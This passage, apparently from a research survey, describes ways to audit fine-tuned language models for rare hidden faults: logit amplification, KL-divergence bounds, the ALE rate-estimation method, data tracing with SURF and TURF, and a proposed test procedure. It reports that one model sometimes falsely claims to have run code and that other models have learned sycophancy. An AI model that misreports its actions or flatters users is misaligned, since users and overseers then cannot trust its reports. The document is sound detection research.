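where the average is over the amplified model's own answers y. In the example, model A at α = 5 and model B at α = 0.5 are both 0.11 nats from their released versions (a nat is the unit when the logarithm is natural). An auditor can estimate D by adding up the divergence at each token of the sampled answers.

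The six fine-tuned models' failure curves lined up on this scale although Reichherzer and colleagues had trained three towards secure code and three towards insecure code. Models with more training needed a smaller coefficient to reach the same failure rate, and at the same training step the insecure models' logits had moved further than the secure models'. The researchers measured divergence from the starting checkpoint, but an auditor looking for shortcuts should measure it from the released model.

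The distance also limits how rare the behaviour can be in the released model. Let q be its rate there and P its rate after amplification. Then

D ≥ P ln(P/q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − q))

This follows from a formula in the same paper, which splits D into the right-hand side plus two terms that cannot be negative. If the amplified model flatters in half its answers, the released model must flatter at least this often on the same prompts:

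| Distance from the released model | Lowest possible rate in the released model |
| --- | --- |
| 1 nat | 1 in 29 |
| 3 nats | 1 in 1,600 |
| 10 nats | 1 in 1.9 billion |

A behaviour that becomes common after slight amplification must already have been present at a measurable rate. The bound is much less useful for long answers, because divergence accumulates with every token. It also assumes both models use the same sampling settings, and it does not account for errors by the judge.

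### Estimating the true rate

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* (ALE, October 2026), Reichherzer and colleagues adapted amplification, a method for detecting rare behaviours, to measure them.

Their coefficient, written a here, runs in the opposite direction to α because they reverse the safety fine-tuning. The starting checkpoint is at a = 0, the fine-tuned model is at a = −1, and positive values lie past the starting checkpoint, away from the fine-tuned model.

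In the main example, Qwen3-8B completes a function that compares two secret tokens. The secure version always takes the same time. The failure is a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand ordinary answers usually contain no failures, and measuring the failure rate before and after fine-tuning by direct counting took a few hundred thousand answers.

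1. **Amplify.** Sample answers at a range of positive a, using logit amplification, until failures become common.
2. **Locate.** Choose one value of a for the measurement. The logarithm of the failure rate first rises in a roughly straight line, then flattens as the rate nears 100%. The best place to measure is near the top of the straight part, where failures are plentiful.
3. **Estimate.** Draw 1,024 new answers at that value, label them, and extrapolate the failure rate back down to a = 0 and a = −1.

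The second step needs no labels, although its aim is to find where failures are common. The researchers treat the model as if it had only two possible answers, one failing and one safe. If the starting checkpoint fails at rate q, a model that always fails is ln(1/q) nats away from it. The level at which the divergence stops growing therefore gives a rough value for q, and each smaller divergence gives a rough failure rate. These rates are too crude to report, but they show where growth is steady. In the example, the researchers used this method to choose a = 4.5.

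For the third step, a single batch must supply both the failure rate and its slope. For each failing answer y, the researchers compute how quickly its log-probability changes with a:

G(y) = Σ_t ( d(y_t) − E[d] )

Here d is the starting checkpoint's log-probability for a token minus the fine-tuned model's, and E[d] is its average over the tokens the amplified model might have written at that point. The average of G over the failing answers equals the slope of the log failure rate. At a = 4.5, 124 of the 1,024 answers failed, or 12%. If the average of G were 1.5 (an invented figure), the starting checkpoint's estimated failure rate would be 0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 4.5), about 1 in 7,000, and the fine-tuned model's would be about 1 in 32,000.

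ALE makes a second estimate from the same batch by *importance sampling*, which weights each failure by how much less likely the target model was to write it than the amplified model was. This estimate doesn't assume a straight line, but it can miss kinds of failure that the amplified model rarely produces.

The researchers compared these estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 from short expressions and 12 from whole functions in the security benchmark CWEval. They also tested a competing method adapted from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which applies importance sampling to answers from deliberately unsafe versions of a model. The errors below are factors, so 1.36 means that a typical estimate was 36% too high or about 26% too low.

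| Method | Median error, expressions | Median error, functions | Spread, functions | Answers labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE, extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 21,500 |
| ALE, importance sampling | 1.35 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 21,500 |
| Rival method | 1.19 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 76,800 |

Extrapolation estimated 37 of the 41 rates to within a factor of three. Its worst estimates on functions were five times too high and about eight times too low. Direct counting, with 1,024 ordinary answers per rate and no amplification, found no failures for 30 of 49 rates from short expressions. With the same number of labels, ALE had a median error of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for an earlier method by Pernice and Aranguri that fits a line through several labelled points.

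More amplification made the estimates worse. When the researchers set *a* two units below the chosen point, 29 of 35 estimates were still within a factor of three, but only 6 were at one unit above it. ALE therefore does not extrapolate if more than half the answers fail. The researchers added this rule after seeing one case where the method would have overestimated two rates by factors of 11 and 71.

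These results are good but cover a narrow range. The comparison includes only rates for which direct counting found at least five failures, and the researchers chose the CWEval tasks by hand. All the tests used one model, fixed prompts and short code. The accuracy tests covered only failures that fine-tuning suppressed. To measure a shortcut that preference training added, an auditor would amplify forwards and extrapolate back to α = 0. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, but nobody appears to have tried it on flattery or length, which are also harder to label than an equality test.

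### Faults that amplification misses

Finding no fault is also weak evidence that none exists. Amplification multiplies the difference between two models on the prompts the auditor uses. If a fault appears only in a rare context and no prompt supplies it, the difference may be zero, in which case no value of α will reveal the fault. When 1 user prompt in 1,000 has the right context, a set of 200 has an 18% chance of including one.

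*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses a similar problem in forecasting failures from a small test set. The forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error, but they can be too low if the test set misses a rare kind of input on which the model often fails. Google DeepMind's auditing agents also had trouble working out in which contexts a change in a model appeared, and were much better at identifying what had changed.

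Limited-parameter fine-tuning does not require a prompt that triggers the hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports a test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier study had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered these claims. The researchers trained 5% of an adapter's weights on examples of such claims, and the behaviour reached 64% of the level produced by training the whole adapter. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had not found, the figure was 0%. But the auditor has to guess the behaviour in advance, and the researchers did not establish the method's false alarm rate.

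The method can also miss a fault learned in an earlier stage of training, because subtracting the starting checkpoint removes it from the weight change. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured several odd habits that Tülu 3, an open assistant whose training data is all public, had learned in supervised fine-tuning, such as giving very short answers in Malay. DPO and later reinforcement learning strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. Amplifying the DPO weight change would therefore expose only the habits that DPO had strengthened.

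Finally, a larger change can mask a smaller one. Suppose DPO changed a model's formatting so much that its output breaks down above α = 2, and also added 0.1 to the log-odds of a fault that now appears in 1% of answers. At α = 2 the fault still appears in only 1.2% of answers, and the auditor can't raise α further without the output breaking down. Removing the formatting change first would help only if the auditor can separate it from the fault.

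### How many alarms are true?

Suppose an auditor lists 100 suspected behaviours, 5 of which are real faults in the released model. Suppose also that the test detects 80% of real faults and gives a false alarm for 10% of the rest. These figures are invented, since nobody appears to have measured either rate for amplification.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 real faults | 4 | 1 |
| 95 others | 9.5 | 85.5 |

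Only 4 of the 13.5 alarms are true, or about 30%. The test is fairly accurate, but harmless behaviours so outnumber real faults that most alarms are false. A follow-up check that kept 90% of the true alarms and removed 90% of the false ones would raise the share of true alarms to 79%. The follow-up has to fail for different reasons than the first test, because having the same judge assess the same amplified model again would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

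Google DeepMind estimated its agents' false alarm rate by giving them two identical models to compare, and found that it was low. The same check can't measure false alarms from amplification, because the difference between identical models is zero and every value of α gives back the original model. An amplification test needs a control model that has changed in some harmless way.

### Tracing a shortcut to its data

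If an alarm survives these checks, the next step is to find its cause. Murray and colleagues built two tools for this. SURF searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, and TURF traces the behaviour to patterns in the training data.

SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes answered with computer code when a question merely used formal language. To explain such a failure, TURF first has a language model describe every training prompt and every training answer with ten short phrases. It groups similar phrases about prompts into 25,000 clusters. It then describes the faulty answer in the same way, picks out the phrases most responsible for the fault, and finds the 1,000 most similar phrases about training answers. Finally, it counts which features of the faulty prompt are most common among the matching training prompts.

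In this case, "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" matched 831 of the 1,000. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset. The model had apparently learned that formal words signal a request for code.

A match like this shows only a correlation, so the researchers tested the cause of another fault by retraining the model. Tülu 3 denied some true claims, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 examples that correctly rejected false claims in the same format, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. These examples came from a dataset meant partly to reduce sycophancy. When the researchers removed such examples, or added ones that accepted true claims, the retrained models denied fewer true claims and still rejected over 90% of false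 ones.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, where each prompt has one answer. For preference data, TURF would need to look for features that the chosen answer has and the rejected one lacks. Goodfire's probe-based method already works on preference pairs. It looks for pairs in which the difference in the model's activations between the two answers resembles the change that DPO caused. Removing the 30,000 closest matches and retraining reduced OLMo 2's new compliance with harmful requests by 63%.

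Sycophancy again proved harder. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the same method to sycophancy learned through DPO, and removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce it, probably because many pairs each contribute a little. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found that, for broad behaviours learned in supervised fine-tuning, removing the most suspicious examples often worked worse than removing random ones. So if a behaviour disappears after retraining without the suspect data, that is good evidence that the data caused it, but the data may still have contributed even if the behaviour remains.

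### A proposed test procedure

The following procedure is a proposal. Researchers have tried several of its steps separately, but nobody appears to have published a test that combines them.

| Step | Question it answers | Tried so far? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Sweep α, recording the KL divergence, the behaviour's rate and the share of broken answers | Does the behaviour appear before the output breaks down? | Yes, in parts |
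| 2. Amplify a random weight change of equal size | Would any movement of the weights cause it? | Apparently not |
| 3. Amplify a weight change from length-balanced data | Does it depend on the length imbalance in the data? | Apparently not |
| 4. Look for the behaviour at α = 0 and α = −1 | Does the released model have it, and did training increase it? | Yes, by Goodfire and by Reichherzer and colleagues |
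| 5. Retrain without the suspect data | Did that data cause it? | Yes, but not after a finding from amplification |

The auditor should choose the prompts and the judge before starting, and have people who don't know which model wrote each answer check some of the judge's labels.

If the random change in step 2 used ordinary random numbers, it would be more diffuse than a real weight change, so a fairer control keeps the strengths of the patterns in each matrix and randomises their directions. This change may still alter the outputs by a very different amount than the real one, so the auditor should compare the two models at equal KL divergence as well as at equal α. The control can reveal damage, but it is too easy a test for flattery, because random changes are unlikely to produce fluent compliments. A model trained on randomly labelled preference pairs would be a harder test.

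Step 3 tests only for length. For another suspected shortcut, such as bullet points, the developer would balance the data for that feature instead.

Step 4 matters most for a decision about release, and the number of answers it requires depends on how rare the behaviour is. If the KL bound gives a minimum rate of 1 in 1,600, a sample of about 4,800 ordinary answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Finding none would suggest a mistake in the measurement. Showing that training increased the rate requires more answers. To distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, with an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the auditor would need about 47,000 answers from each model. A forward version of ALE could reduce this number considerably if it proved accurate.

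Step 5 usually takes the most compute, so it makes sense to do it last. It needs its own control, a model retrained after removing the same amount of randomly chosen data. The developer should also amplify both retrained models to the same KL divergence, because a fault that has become too rare to count in ordinary answers may still be there.
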